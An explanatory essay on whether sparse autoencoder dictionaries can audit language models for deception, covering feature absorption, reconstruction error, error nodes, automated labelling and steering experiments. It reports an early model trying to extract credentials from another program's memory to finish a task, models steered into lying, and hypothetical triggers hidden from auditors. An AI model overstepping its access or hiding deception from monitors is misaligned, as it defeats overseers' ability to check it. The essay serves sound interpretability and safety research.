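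The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active entries as the largest ones. Splitting may therefore come mainly from limiting active entries too tightly. They think Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had this problem, which would explain the cluster of related San Francisco entries.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty. In a dictionary that minimises the loss, no entry can fire only when another is active. For example, "labrador" and "dog" cannot both appear with their ordinary meanings, because every labrador is a dog. The SAE has to split "dog" into breeds or make it mean "dogs other than labradors". A larger dictionary does not solve the problem, because splitting never has to stop.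 With unlimited entries, one of the solutions with the lowest loss is the useless list mentioned earlier, which has an entry for every activation. Dorrell stresses that this is a property of the method, not evidence that models lack general features.

Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of entries in a GPT-2 dictionary and found none that broke the rule on the kind of text used for training. Peng and colleagues, however, found 114,762 pairs of general and specific entries, such as food and potatoes, in their largest dictionary for one model. They probably disagree because they study different training objectives. Dorrell studies a penalty on total activity, which always rewards merging two active entries into one. Peng and colleagues fix the number of active entries and require the directions to be distinct, which rules out a separate entry for every activation.

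Peng and colleagues also disagree with Chanin and colleagues about how strongly features fire. Absorption works perfectly when the general feature is always at least as strong as the specific one. If deception has strength 0.5 and falsified test results have strength 1, the merged entry adds too much deception, and no entry that adds deception can remove the excess. Peng and colleagues assume that such cases occur, so absorption causes errors in their theory. Nobody knows how common these cases are for the features that matter to safety. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their theory on the internal layers of a language model that writes text, where an auditor would need it.

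### Two auditors with different lists

Suppose two honest auditors each train a dictionary of 131,072 entries for the same model, using the same data but different random seeds. If 30% of the entries match, as in Llama 3 8B, the auditors share about 39,000 entries, and each has about 92,000 that the other lacks. One may find an entry for falsified test results while the other finds nothing suspicious, even though neither has made a mistake. A third auditor who uses a different dictionary size could get a third list.

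The auditor who found the entry can give its direction to the other auditor, who can check when it is present in the model's activations and what happens when it is removed. This test uses the model itself, so the second dictionary doesn't need to contain the entry. The discovery could still be false, for example if the SAE merged two harmless features, but the auditors can investigate a claim about a specific direction.

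An auditor who finds no dangerous feature has no direction to give others to examine. The claim that the model has no such feature must hold for the model itself, not only for one description of it, so any equally good dictionary could contain a counterexample. Even if one run lists no dangerous features, the next might.

Training more dictionaries helps with differences that are due to chance. If an entry appears in 5% of runs, the probability of finding it at least once in n independent runs is

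1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 64% for 20 runs and over 99% for 96. The auditors would have to read a much longer combined list, and an entry that appears in one run in 10,000 would probably still be missing. Extra runs also help much less against absorption. The loss rewards the same gap in every run, so all 96 dictionaries could contain a deception entry that does not activate on falsified test results.

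## What do dictionaries leave unexplained in the model's activations?

Even if two auditors agreed on one dictionary, that dictionary would not reproduce the model's activations exactly. The fourth premise of enumerative safety is that this reconstruction error is negligible.

### Unexplained variance and damaged predictions

One measure of the error is the unexplained variance, which was at most 35% in the dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. Another is how much worse the model predicts the next token when researchers replace one layer's activations with the reconstructions and run the remaining layers as usual.

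Two reconstructions can have the same squared error but different effects on the later layers. Suppose an activation is (10, 1) and the later layers use only the second number. The reconstructions (9, 1) and (10, 0) both have a squared error of 1, which is about 1% of the activation's squared length. Only (10, 0) affects the later layers, because it removes the number they use.

Researchers usually measure damage to predictions by the increase in the model's loss, which depends only on the probability it gave to the correct token. This measure can miss changes too, because it ignores how the remaining probability is divided among other tokens. If the model gives Paris 60% and Lyon 30% before the replacement, and Paris 60% and Rome 30% after it, the loss is the same whenever Paris is correct. Researchers therefore also use the KL divergence, which compares the two full sets of probabilities.

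When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at just one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from their dictionary of 16 million entries, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a more common measure, because that measure compares the damage with the effect of setting the whole activation to zero, which wrecks the model. Suppose the normal loss is 2 and zeroing the activation raises it to 12. A score of 98.2% then means a loss of 2.18. Language models improve so slowly with computing power that even this small increase can cancel the gain from most of the computing power used to train them.

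Gao and colleagues found that the damage to the model's predictions varied regularly with the reconstruction error across dictionaries of different sizes. Some newer dictionaries are trained to reduce both. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned part of Gemma Scope 2 to reduce the KL divergence as well as the squared error, so that the dictionaries would favour information that affects the model's predictions.

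### When one direction dominates the score

Recent dictionaries can explain far more than 65% of the variance in a model's activations, but this figure may overstate how much they have improved. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained dictionaries that explained 99.96% of the variance in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B. Nearly all of that variance lay along one direction, which the dictionaries reconstructed almost perfectly. They left 33% of the variance in all other directions unexplained.

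Suppose the total variance in a model's activations is 1,000, of which 999 lies along one direction. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction perfectly and explains 70% of the remaining variance misses 0.3 out of 1,000. It explains 99.97% of the total variance, although it misses 30% of the variance outside that direction.

The cause is massive activations, enormous values that models produce in a few dimensions of the activation and on a few tokens, often the first. They seem to help the model direct its attention, and many hardly depend on the text. Ignoring the first token reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share stays at 99.7%.

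Across the models Delisle and Tan tested, standard dictionaries left 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. These dictionaries had only four times as many entries as the activations had dimensions, so larger ones would probably explain more. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share of variance was about 2.1 times as high outside the dominant direction as it was overall.

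The dominant direction also distorts a common test of which entries matter most, which is to remove one entry and measure the damage. Suppose two entries contribute (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), which add up to (2, 0). Removing the second leaves (1, 0.5), so the later layers receive a false signal of 0.5 in the second coordinate. The second entry looks important mainly because it had been cancelling that signal. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 entries ranked most important had no match in a dictionary trained from another random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 entries chosen at random.

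Delisle and Tan address this by removing the dominant direction before training the dictionary and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, 73–99.5% of the top 50 entries then had a match in another run, up from 4–39.5%. The remaining error fell by about a third in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by less than 5% in the other models tested.

Error also varies between layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports that, on the same prompts, dictionaries left 6% of the variance unexplained at the first layer of one model and 53% at layer 22. Low error at one layer is therefore weak evidence of low error at others, so an auditor would need to check every layer.

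### Why an average says little about rare features

Suppose a feature is present on one token in a million, and that on those tokens it accounts for a tenth of the activation's typical squared length. Its share of the total variance is about

0.1 × 0.000001 = 0.0000001

or one ten-millionth. A dictionary could miss this feature completely and still explain 99.99999% of the variance. If a dictionary leaves 35% unexplained, the missing part has room for 3.5 million such features.

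Measuring the damage to predictions doesn't help much, because the loss is averaged over all tokens. Suppose the feature matters on one token in a million, and without it the probability of the correct token falls from 90% to 1%. The loss on those tokens rises by ln(90), or about 4.5, but the average loss rises by only 0.0000045. In the earlier example, replacing GPT-4's activations raised the loss by 0.18, about 40,000 times as much.

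An auditor could look at the error on individual tokens instead. The missing feature would leave an extra 10% of the squared length unexplained on the tokens where it occurs. But if the dictionary typically leaves 35% unexplained, and that share varies from token to token, an extra 10% would be hard to notice. The same feature would stand out if the typical error were 1%, so reducing the average error has some value even for finding rare features.

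In a note on "dark matter" in Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Olah roughly estimated how many rare features dictionaries might be missing. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the model also had information about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah assumed there were at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood. This suggested at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. He thought extremely rare features might be the vast majority, though less important because they seldom occur.

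### The structure of the error

A dictionary's reconstruction error can change a model's predictions more than random noise of the same size, which gives auditors more reason to worry about it. In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested dictionaries for GPT-2 by comparing each reconstructed activation with a random point at the same distance from the original. In the residual stream, the reconstruction changed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random point did, measured by KL divergence. Gurnee called the errors pathological and suspected that the dictionaries were missing important parts of what the model represents.

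Two later studies, cited in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), made the errors look less strange by changing the comparison. The researchers moved the activation along the difference between two real activations instead of in a random direction, and the gap disappeared. A random direction in a space of hundreds of dimensions mostly changes things that don't affect the model's output, while two real activations differ in ways that do. Reconstruction errors may therefore be no more harmful than ordinary changes in the activations, though they are still more harmful than random noise.

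Engels and colleagues use "dark matter" for everything a dictionary leaves unexplained in an activation, not only for rare features. They studied 329 dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried to predict this unexplained part, the error, from the activation with a linear formula. In most cases, the formula predicted 70–95% of the variation in the error's size across tokens. It also predicted about half of the error itself, although this ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries.

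Missing features could produce such a predictable error. Suppose a dictionary has an entry for the direction (1, 0) but none for (0, 1). It reconstructs (4, 3) as (4, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 3). The error always keeps the activation's second coordinate and has zero for the first, so it is a linear function of the activation. Adding the missing entry would remove the error.

The rest of the error is harder to explain. In the middle layers that Engels and colleagues examined most closely, it stayed roughly the same size as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active entries was fixed. In some other layers it shrank a little. The middle-layer result fits the scaling formula of Gao and colleagues, in which part of the error remains no matter how many entries a dictionary has.

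Engels and colleagues found several signs that this persistent part contains fewer undiscovered features than the predictable part. They trained a new dictionary on each part of the error from a Gemma 2 9B dictionary. The one trained on the persistent part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the predictable part, and its entries were about five percentage points less interpretable. The differences are modest, so the persistent part may still contain some features.

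The persistent part of the error may also contain mistakes that the SAE introduces. The error is the activation minus the reconstruction, so if the SAE wrongly activates an entry, that entry's contribution appears in the error with the opposite sign. Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the persistent part from the SAE's output, which is consistent with this explanation, but they warn that the persistent part is calculated partly from that output. They also replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of entries. This reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the persistent part almost unchanged, so the encoder's choices do not seem to be the main cause.

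The source of the persistent part of the error matters for an audit. If the SAE introduces it, nothing in the model is missing from the list. If it reflects structure that a sum of directions cannot describe, such as some of the features discussed earlier, a larger dictionary would never include it. Engels and colleagues found that both parts of the error damage the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, but this does not identify the source, because removing something the model uses and adding something false could do equal damage.

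### Error nodes in circuits

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built the kind of map that a circuit-level check needs. They did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller 18-layer model, using a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its entries reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

With the transcoder's output in place of its MLPs, the smaller model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was demanding because it included only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the substitute changed half of the answers, so it was not a faithful copy of the model.

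To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the missing part of each MLP output back in. Their attribution graph shows this part as error nodes, which influence other nodes but have no inputs of their own, and which researchers cannot interpret. With the error nodes included, the outputs match the original model's exactly, however poor the dictionary is. Even an empty dictionary would give an exact match, because the error nodes would contain the whole MLP output.

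Suppose a refusal feature receives 3 units of input from a feature for malware and 2 from an error node. Researchers can conclude that the malware feature contributed to the refusal, but they can't rule out other causes. The other 2 units could come from a feature for deception, a hundred harmless features or an error in the transcoder's output.

In one graph that Ameisen and colleagues offer as representative, known nodes supplied 80% of the input to other nodes, weighted by importance. Only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error node. The second figure is lower because the unexplained share grows with each step along a path. If known nodes supply 80% of the input at each step, the known share after two steps is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

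A full graph can have millions of connections, so the graphs that people read are pruned and even less complete. In one example, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 reduced the explained share of the input from 87% to 70%.

Error nodes can also hide the whole explanation. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the refusal features. This did not surprise them, since the prompt looked very different from the transcoder's training text, but an auditor needs to understand unusual prompts too.

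A preliminary study, *what is the functional role of sae errors*, suggests that error nodes carry information specific to the prompt. It examined how Gemma 2 2B chooses a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". Replacing an error node's value with its value from a contrasting sentence pushed the model towards the other form of the verb. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream did much more harm than removing those in the attention and MLP outputs. On prompts where the model was confident, a circuit of about 1,000 nodes recovered 53% of the model's performance on average, but it worked well on only about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the rest.

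An auditor who finds no deception feature in a graph can therefore conclude only that the known nodes do not include one. To rule out a deception circuit, the auditor would also have to show that the error nodes contain nothing relevant, and those nodes have no labels.

Even a transcoder with no error on its training data could reach the right outputs by different steps from the model's and then fail on unfamiliar inputs, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. The blog post *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* demonstrates the problem in a small artificial model with a known circuit. Suppose A activates B, and B activates C. A cross-layer transcoder can represent this as A activating C directly, because its entries can write to several later layers. Common sparsity penalties can favour this shortcut. If B were the deceptive step, the graph would show a path from the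 prompt to the answer without any deception in it. The post offers only preliminary evidence that similar discrepancies occur in real language models.

Researchers can test a proposed circuit by changing a feature and checking whether the original model responds as the circuit predicts. When Ameisen and colleagues did this, the predicted and actual changes were fairly similar one layer later (cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged increasingly over further layers. Such experiments can support the claim that a particular connection exists, but they are less useful for ruling out connections that nobody has proposed.

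### Would understanding 99.9% of a model be enough?

In a 2025 post about the limits of interpretability, Nanda asked whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule out deception. One reader proposed that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% that might contain a deception circuit.

A developer could permanently replace the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. The deployed system would then not contain the part of the activations that the dictionary leaves unexplained, so nobody would have to show that this part was harmless. However, the model would be less capable. Replacing the activations of a single layer of GPT-4 lowered its performance as much as a 90% cut in training compute would have, and the transcoder for the 18-layer model changed half of the model's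 answers on a difficult test.

Another participant agreed in principle, but said that no explanation so far had accounted for more than roughly 20–50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. By one measure, dictionaries for Qwen 2.5 7B have already passed 99.9%, explaining 99.96% of the variance, but they miss a third of the variance outside one direction. The proposal therefore depends heavily on what the 99.9% refers to.

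Nanda disagreed with the proposal, at least as researchers currently use the word "understand". He argued that reconstructions could "smuggle in lots of things" through the exact strengths of the active entries, and that entries might not mean quite what researchers think.

A dictionary entry labelled "Python code" might have a strength of 2 on ordinary programs and 2.5 on programs that contain a secret trigger. An inspector would see the same label in both cases. But a later neuron that subtracts 2.2 and applies a ReLU would output 0 for the ordinary program and 0.3 for the one with the trigger, so the model could react to the trigger. If 300 entries were active and each had two distinguishable strengths, together they could carry 300 bits, enough to specify about 19 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Rounding the strengths to a few fixed values would limit how much information they could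 hide, but would also increase the reconstruction error.

Nanda accepted that a stricter definition of understanding might solve this, and he might then agree with the proposal. He would still worry about what could emerge from a very long list of rules of thumb that each make sense alone. He also thought there was a more than 0.1% chance that a superintelligent system could deliberately hide something in a model that researchers thought they understood. But his main concern was practical, because he doubted that researchers could reach 99.9% at all.

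## Can the millions of entries be labelled correctly?

Inspectors need a label for each entry, because even a dictionary that rebuilt every activation perfectly would only be a list of numbered directions. The fifth premise of enumerative safety is that these labels are correct. Nobody can write millions of labels by hand, so language models write them and other language models grade them.

### How a language model labels an entry

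Bills and others introduced the usual method in 2023, when they used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted it for sparse autoencoders. Their version has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large sample of text (10 million tokens in their case) and record where each entry fires.
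2. Show a language model some of the extracts on which an entry fires, with the relevant tokens marked. Many researchers use only the extracts with the strongest activity. Paulo and colleagues used 40 extracts of 32 tokens each.
3. Have the language model describe what the extracts have in common. For an entry that fired on "circle back", "retreat" and "regression", it wrote a label about movement or change, often a return or reversal.
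4. Give the label to another language model, have it predict where the entry fires in other extracts, and score the predictions.

In the original scoring method, called simulation, the second model predicts the entry's activity on every token. If the true activities on four tokens are 0, 0, 6 and 8 and the predictions are 0, 0, 5 and 9, the correlation between them is 0.98, a very high score. Paulo and colleagues introduced tests that need less compute. In detection, the second model only has to pick out the extracts on which the entry fires. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in an extract are the right ones. Fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings of 81 labels, with a correlation of 0.69.

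Labelling is cheap, at an estimated $200 per million entries. Checking the labels costs more, with detection alone coming to about $5,900 per million.

### What the scores miss

An entry's strongest activations may not be typical of it. Suppose an entry activates strongly on phishing emails and weakly on any request for personal details. A label based on the strongest extracts would mention only phishing, but would still score well if tested only on strong activations. Paulo and colleagues found that such labels were concise and specific but worked much less well on weaker activations. Labels based on the full range of activations covered more cases but were sometimes too broad to be useful.

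The scores also barely reflect cases where an entry fails to fire on text that fits its label. The earlier "deception" entry, for example, misses falsified test results (100 tokens in a million) because of absorption. A detection test might use 100 examples on which the entry fires and 100 random ones on which it doesn't. The chance that any of the random examples involves falsified test results is only about 1%. Even if one did, a reader who trusted the label would get 199 of the 200 examples right.

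*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a similar problem with an entry that fires on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" never appears without "Hello" in the test data, the label "Tom" gets a perfect score even though it is too broad. The researchers checked labels against exact text patterns and found that about half were almost perfect, while the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

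An entry might fire on computer code only when a planted phrase appears earlier in the prompt. If the phrase lies outside the 32-token extract given to the language model, the model will probably label the entry "computer code". That label omits the condition, which could be the most important part for an audit. Paulo and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on entries that depend on longer passages.

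Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, tested labels more directly by having a language model write new texts from each label alone. They then measured how reliably these texts activated the entry more strongly than ordinary text did. A score of 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. One entry fired on the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was only "belt", so texts about ordinary belts did not activate it.

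The table gives their average scores for Neuronpedia's labels on two Gemma 2 2B dictionaries. The last column measures how much steering with an entry can increase the labelled concept in the model's output. It would be 1 if some steering strength put the concept into every output.

| Entries | New texts activate the entry | Steering produces the concept |
|---|---|---|
| About 16,000 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
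| About 65,000 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

With better prompts, Puri and colleagues raised the scores in the first column to 0.57 and 0.46, so the earlier scores were low partly because of the labels, not the entries. The larger dictionary still scored lower, whereas Paulo and colleagues had found that larger dictionaries score higher. The results probably differ because examples of a narrow entry are easy to tell apart from random text, but the entry itself is hard to describe exactly. Enumerative safety needs both very large dictionaries and exact descriptions.

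The low steering scores point to another gap in the labels. Most describe the text that activates an entry, but an auditor also wants to know what the entry makes the model do. Paulo and colleagues found an entry in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words about reputation. The text that activated it had no simple description, and the entry's label scored 0.6 on detection, where guessing gives 0.5. Among the entries they tested, those with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly more interpretable effects on output. An auditor who skipped entries with poor scores might therefore miss some whose effects are easy to describe.

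### Ten million labels

Suppose that a dictionary has 10 million entries and that 99% of the labels are correct, which is much better than the results above. Then 100,000 labels are wrong. If ten of the entries matter to the audit and the errors fall at random, the probability that all ten have correct labels is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

This leaves a 10% chance that a wrong label hides at least one of them. The auditor doesn't know which labels are wrong, so finding a hidden entry could mean rechecking the whole list. At one minute per entry and 2,000 working hours a year, that would take one person 83 years.

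Wrong labels also cause false alarms. If one in a hundred labels mentions deception by mistake, the auditor has to investigate 1,000 harmless entries along with the ten that matter. Further tests can expose these false alarms, but the auditor has no reason to test a dangerous entry with a harmless label.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built an AI agent that tests and revises labels. It writes 12 texts that should activate an entry if its label is correct and 12 similar ones that should not, then revises the label when the results don't match. One entry was originally labelled as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, but the agent found that it responded mainly to informal French. For another entry, the agent could not settle on one label because descriptions involving computer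 code, medical research and pharmacology all did about equally well.

A revised label came out best for 64% to 83% of entries, depending on the language model. But up to four revised labels competed with one original, and if all five were equally good, a revised label would win 80% of the time. The French example is better evidence than these figures that testing can correct a serious mistake.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced free-form descriptions with a structured language. The resulting labels were about as accurate as free-form ones, but shorter and more consistent, which should make a long list easier to search.

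*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds expert review to the automated labelling of a dictionary of 16,384 entries. Three language models label each entry independently, and experts compare the labels with the texts on which the entry fires. The experts sort failures by cause, such as a label that misses a shared spelling pattern or topic, or an entry that fires on unrelated texts. A classifier then extends their judgments to entries they have not inspected. This saves much work, but it relies on entries with similar scores and statistics having similar faults, so a rare dangerous entry with ordinary statistics could still pass.

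### Good scores without learned features

Even an accurate label describes only the inputs on which an entry fires, and the entry may not correspond to anything the model learned in training. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers, which left the networks unable to predict text. The researchers then trained SAEs on the networks' activations and labelled the entries in the usual way.

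In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained one. The gap was wider in the smallest models. Scores fell nearly to chance only in a control where the same token received a different random vector each time it appeared.

The labels for the random networks may have been correct. A random network still gives each token a consistent pattern of activity, so an SAE can learn an entry that fires on "Tuesday", and the label "the word Tuesday" will predict its activity well. Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each entry's activity was spread across different tokens. The spread increased in the later layers of the trained models, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties, but not in those of the random models. The trained models' dictionaries therefore contained something that the random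 models' dictionaries lacked, and the average label score did not detect it.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used trained models and instead restricted the SAE, whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values, as described earlier. For one common SAE design on Gemma 2 2B, a language model using the restricted SAE's labels classified texts with an average accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.90 using an unrestricted SAE's labels. The restricted SAEs also did as well as unrestricted ones in a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with the French language.

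However, these dictionaries were only partly random. Training could turn each direction by up to 37° from its starting value (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8), and there were no limits on what the encoder, which determines when each entry fires, could learn. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder's weights at random values, only about 30% of the labels scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not as proof that SAEs learn nothing.

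They also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others, and tested four SAE designs on these activations. All four designs explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the best recovered 43%.

### Entries that match a feature but do nothing

A researcher can also start from a concept rather than an entry, find the concept's direction with a probe, and choose the entry whose direction is most similar. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested whether entries matched this way have the expected effect. The main experiments used a toy model that stored 22 known features in 8 dimensions. A feature counted as recovered if its direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with some entry's direction.

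Bal then removed each matching entry's contribution and checked whether the model's output changed. Removal had no effect for 2 of the 22 recovered features (9%) in a well-trained SAE and 17 of 22 (77%) in a poorly trained one. These entries had the right directions but never fired when their features were present.

Part of the cause is how the toy model stores features. Suppose it represents feature A by the direction (1, 0) and feature B by (−1, 0), and the dictionary has an entry only for B. The cosine similarity between A and this entry is −1, which counts as a perfect match if the sign is ignored. But the entry doesn't activate when A is present, so an auditor couldn't use it to detect A. It could still work for steering, since subtracting B's direction adds A's. A successful steering experiment therefore doesn't show that an entry can be used for monitoring. In the poorly trained TopK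 SAE, many entries never activated because other entries always scored higher.

The percentages come from a toy model, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in language models. Bal also tested a public GPT-2 dictionary against 83 concepts. Only seven had a matching entry, and for one of the seven, removing the entry had no effect. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to nearly 60%. The usual labelling method partly avoids this problem because it starts with texts on which the entry fires.

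Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, proposed a stricter test of whether entries act as their labels suggest. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had worked out how the model does this, so they knew to look for the two names and their order. They could then edit the entries whose descriptions mentioned a name and check whether the model's answer changed accordingly. With some SAEs trained on such sentences, they could edit these properties about as well as with directions computed using the right answers. But such a test takes substantial work for each task and requires knowing the relevant concepts in advance.

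### Searching the labels for safety

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, tried a small version of the search that enumerative safety calls for. They wanted to make models refuse harmful requests by adjusting a small number of weights, and used public dictionaries to decide where to start. They selected the entries whose average activity differed most between safe and unsafe responses. They then prompted Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model, to mark which of these entries had Neuronpedia labels related to safety. The prompt listed subjects such as deception, privacy, dangerous advice and refusal.

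Wang and colleagues give five examples, with labels such as "Moral judgments and ethical considerations" and "Data privacy and user consent". These labels describe subjects a text might discuss, and none of the five describes something the model might do wrong. The paper does not report how many entries Qwen marked or how often its decisions were right.

They checked the result by changing the model's behaviour. Multiplying the activities of 50 safety-related entries by 2.5 reduced the average toxicity of Gemma 2 2B's output on harmful prompts from 0.42 to 0.28, and suppressing the same entries increased it. This is good evidence that the group as a whole affects toxicity, but it doesn't show that all 50 labels are correct, since a few entries could be responsible for most of the change. They don't report the same test on entries that Qwen rejected, which would have helped show whether reading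 the labels added anything to the initial selection.

Most of the dictionary's entries also never reached Qwen. An entry that behaved the same way on the safe and unsafe responses would not have reached it, whatever its label. Excluding such entries makes sense for improving refusals, but a search for unknown dangers would have to include them.

### Handing the reading to AI

Nanda has raised the possibility that more capable AI systems, working as researchers in very large numbers, could inspect every dictionary entry in detail. If each inspection took ten minutes, 10,000 copies of an AI could cover 10 million entries in a week. They could write test cases, intervene on each entry and revise its label, as Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent does on a small scale. However, Nanda expected that using such systems to oversee and control other AIs directly would be a higher priority.

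Olah worried about whether auditors could trust the AI doing the work. He did not think the problem was insurmountable, but he thought many ways around it would make interpretability fail in the same situations as other safety methods. Suppose two AI readers each overlook 10% of dangerous entries. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook a given entry only 1% of the time. If they share the same blind spots, the figure is 10%, and the second reader adds nothing. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among the three labelling models in DECODE has the same weakness. They also cite research in which language models coordinated to produce deceptive labels.

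Olah suggested a middle ground in which AI speeds up the research and people verify the important parts. This works well for entries that the AI readers flag as dangerous. If they flag 50 out of 10 million, people can examine all 50 and repeat the experiments. But people can check only a sample of the 9,999,950 entries labelled harmless. If they check 300 of these labels at random and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are wrong, which still allows about 100,000 wrong labels. To lower that limit to ten, they would have to check about 3 million labels and find no mistakes.

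## Does a deception feature show that a model is deceptive, or its absence that it is not?

Auditors with a complete, correctly labelled dictionary would know everything the model can represent, but they would still have to work out what it will do. The sixth premise of enumerative safety is that a label such as "deception" supports a conclusion about behaviour. This premise can fail because an honest model may have a deception feature, and a dishonest model may be able to deceive without one.

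### Alarming entries in Claude 3 Sonnet

The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet include features for secrecy, manipulation, treacherous turns, self-improving AI, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. The labels alone would worry an inspector, but the texts that activated these features most strongly were mostly about people. The treacherous-turn feature responded to a passage about prosecutors who can break their word once a suspect has confessed, and the feature for biding time responded to stories about characters who wait years for revenge.

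Templeton and colleagues were not surprised by these deception features, because the model's training data surely included many stories of people betraying each other. They warned that a model may represent the concept of lying without being able to lie, or be able to lie without doing so in practice. A deception feature is direct evidence only that the model represents the concept.

Even when a feature related to deception or harm is active, the explanation may be innocent. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude questions about itself, such as what was going on in its head, and looked at which features were active. One represented AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control, and another represented people who say they are fine without meaning it. The researchers warned against inferring malicious goals from these activations. Claude might, for example, use a feature for harmful AI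 to explain that its developers trained it to be harmless.

An observation is evidence of deception only if it is more common in deceptive models than in honest ones. If every capable model has a deception feature, finding one doesn't help an auditor judge whether a capable model is deceptive. But suppose the feature fires when the model reports on its own work in 50% of deceptive models and 5% of honest ones. An auditor who thought there was a 1% chance that the model was deceptive should raise that to about 9% if the feature fires, and lower it to about 0.5% if it doesn't. Neither result would settle whether the model is deceptive, and nobody knows the real percentages.

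### Steering a model towards deception

Templeton and colleagues also clamped entries to test whether they affect behaviour. Clamping fixes an entry's activity at a chosen multiple of its highest observed value. With the secrecy entry at five times its maximum, Claude planned, in a scratchpad where it could think out loud, to lie to the user and keep a secret. With an entry for scam emails at ten times its maximum, it wrote a scam email, which it would normally refuse to do.

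These experiments support the labels, since each entry produced the behaviour its label suggests. They also show that Claude is capable of these behaviours, but not that it tends towards them without steering. When the researchers clamped an entry for hatred and slurs at 20 times its maximum activation, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it. They compared this to forcing the model to do something its training had taught it to resist.

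In another case, Claude made a false statement without any steering. The researchers asked it to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, although a model of this kind can't forget a word that remains in the text it is processing. They noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they clamped this feature at twice its maximum, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not really forget it. Clamping a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

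This is encouraging for research that looks through all of a model's features, because Templeton and colleagues say they might not have thought to look for internal conflict in advance. But an auditor who searched the labels for "deception" or "lying" would not have found the conflict feature. The experiment also covers only one simple prompt, so it does not show that the feature detects lies in general.

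### Opposite effects from the same entry

In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic described an experiment in which a feature's effect depended on how strongly researchers activated it. An early version of the model had to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but it lacked the necessary credentials. When it reported this, the user replied that the model had done this before. The model searched the computer for credentials, then tried to extract them from the memory of another running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code fired at intervals throughout, most strongly when the model proposed tools for reading that memory.

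The researchers replayed this episode while steering with the entry. When they turned it down, the model mostly stopped searching for credentials and pursued the task by ordinary means. When they turned it up, the model also searched less often, but because it called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other settings, a moderate increase made misaligned actions more common, and a larger one led to refusals.

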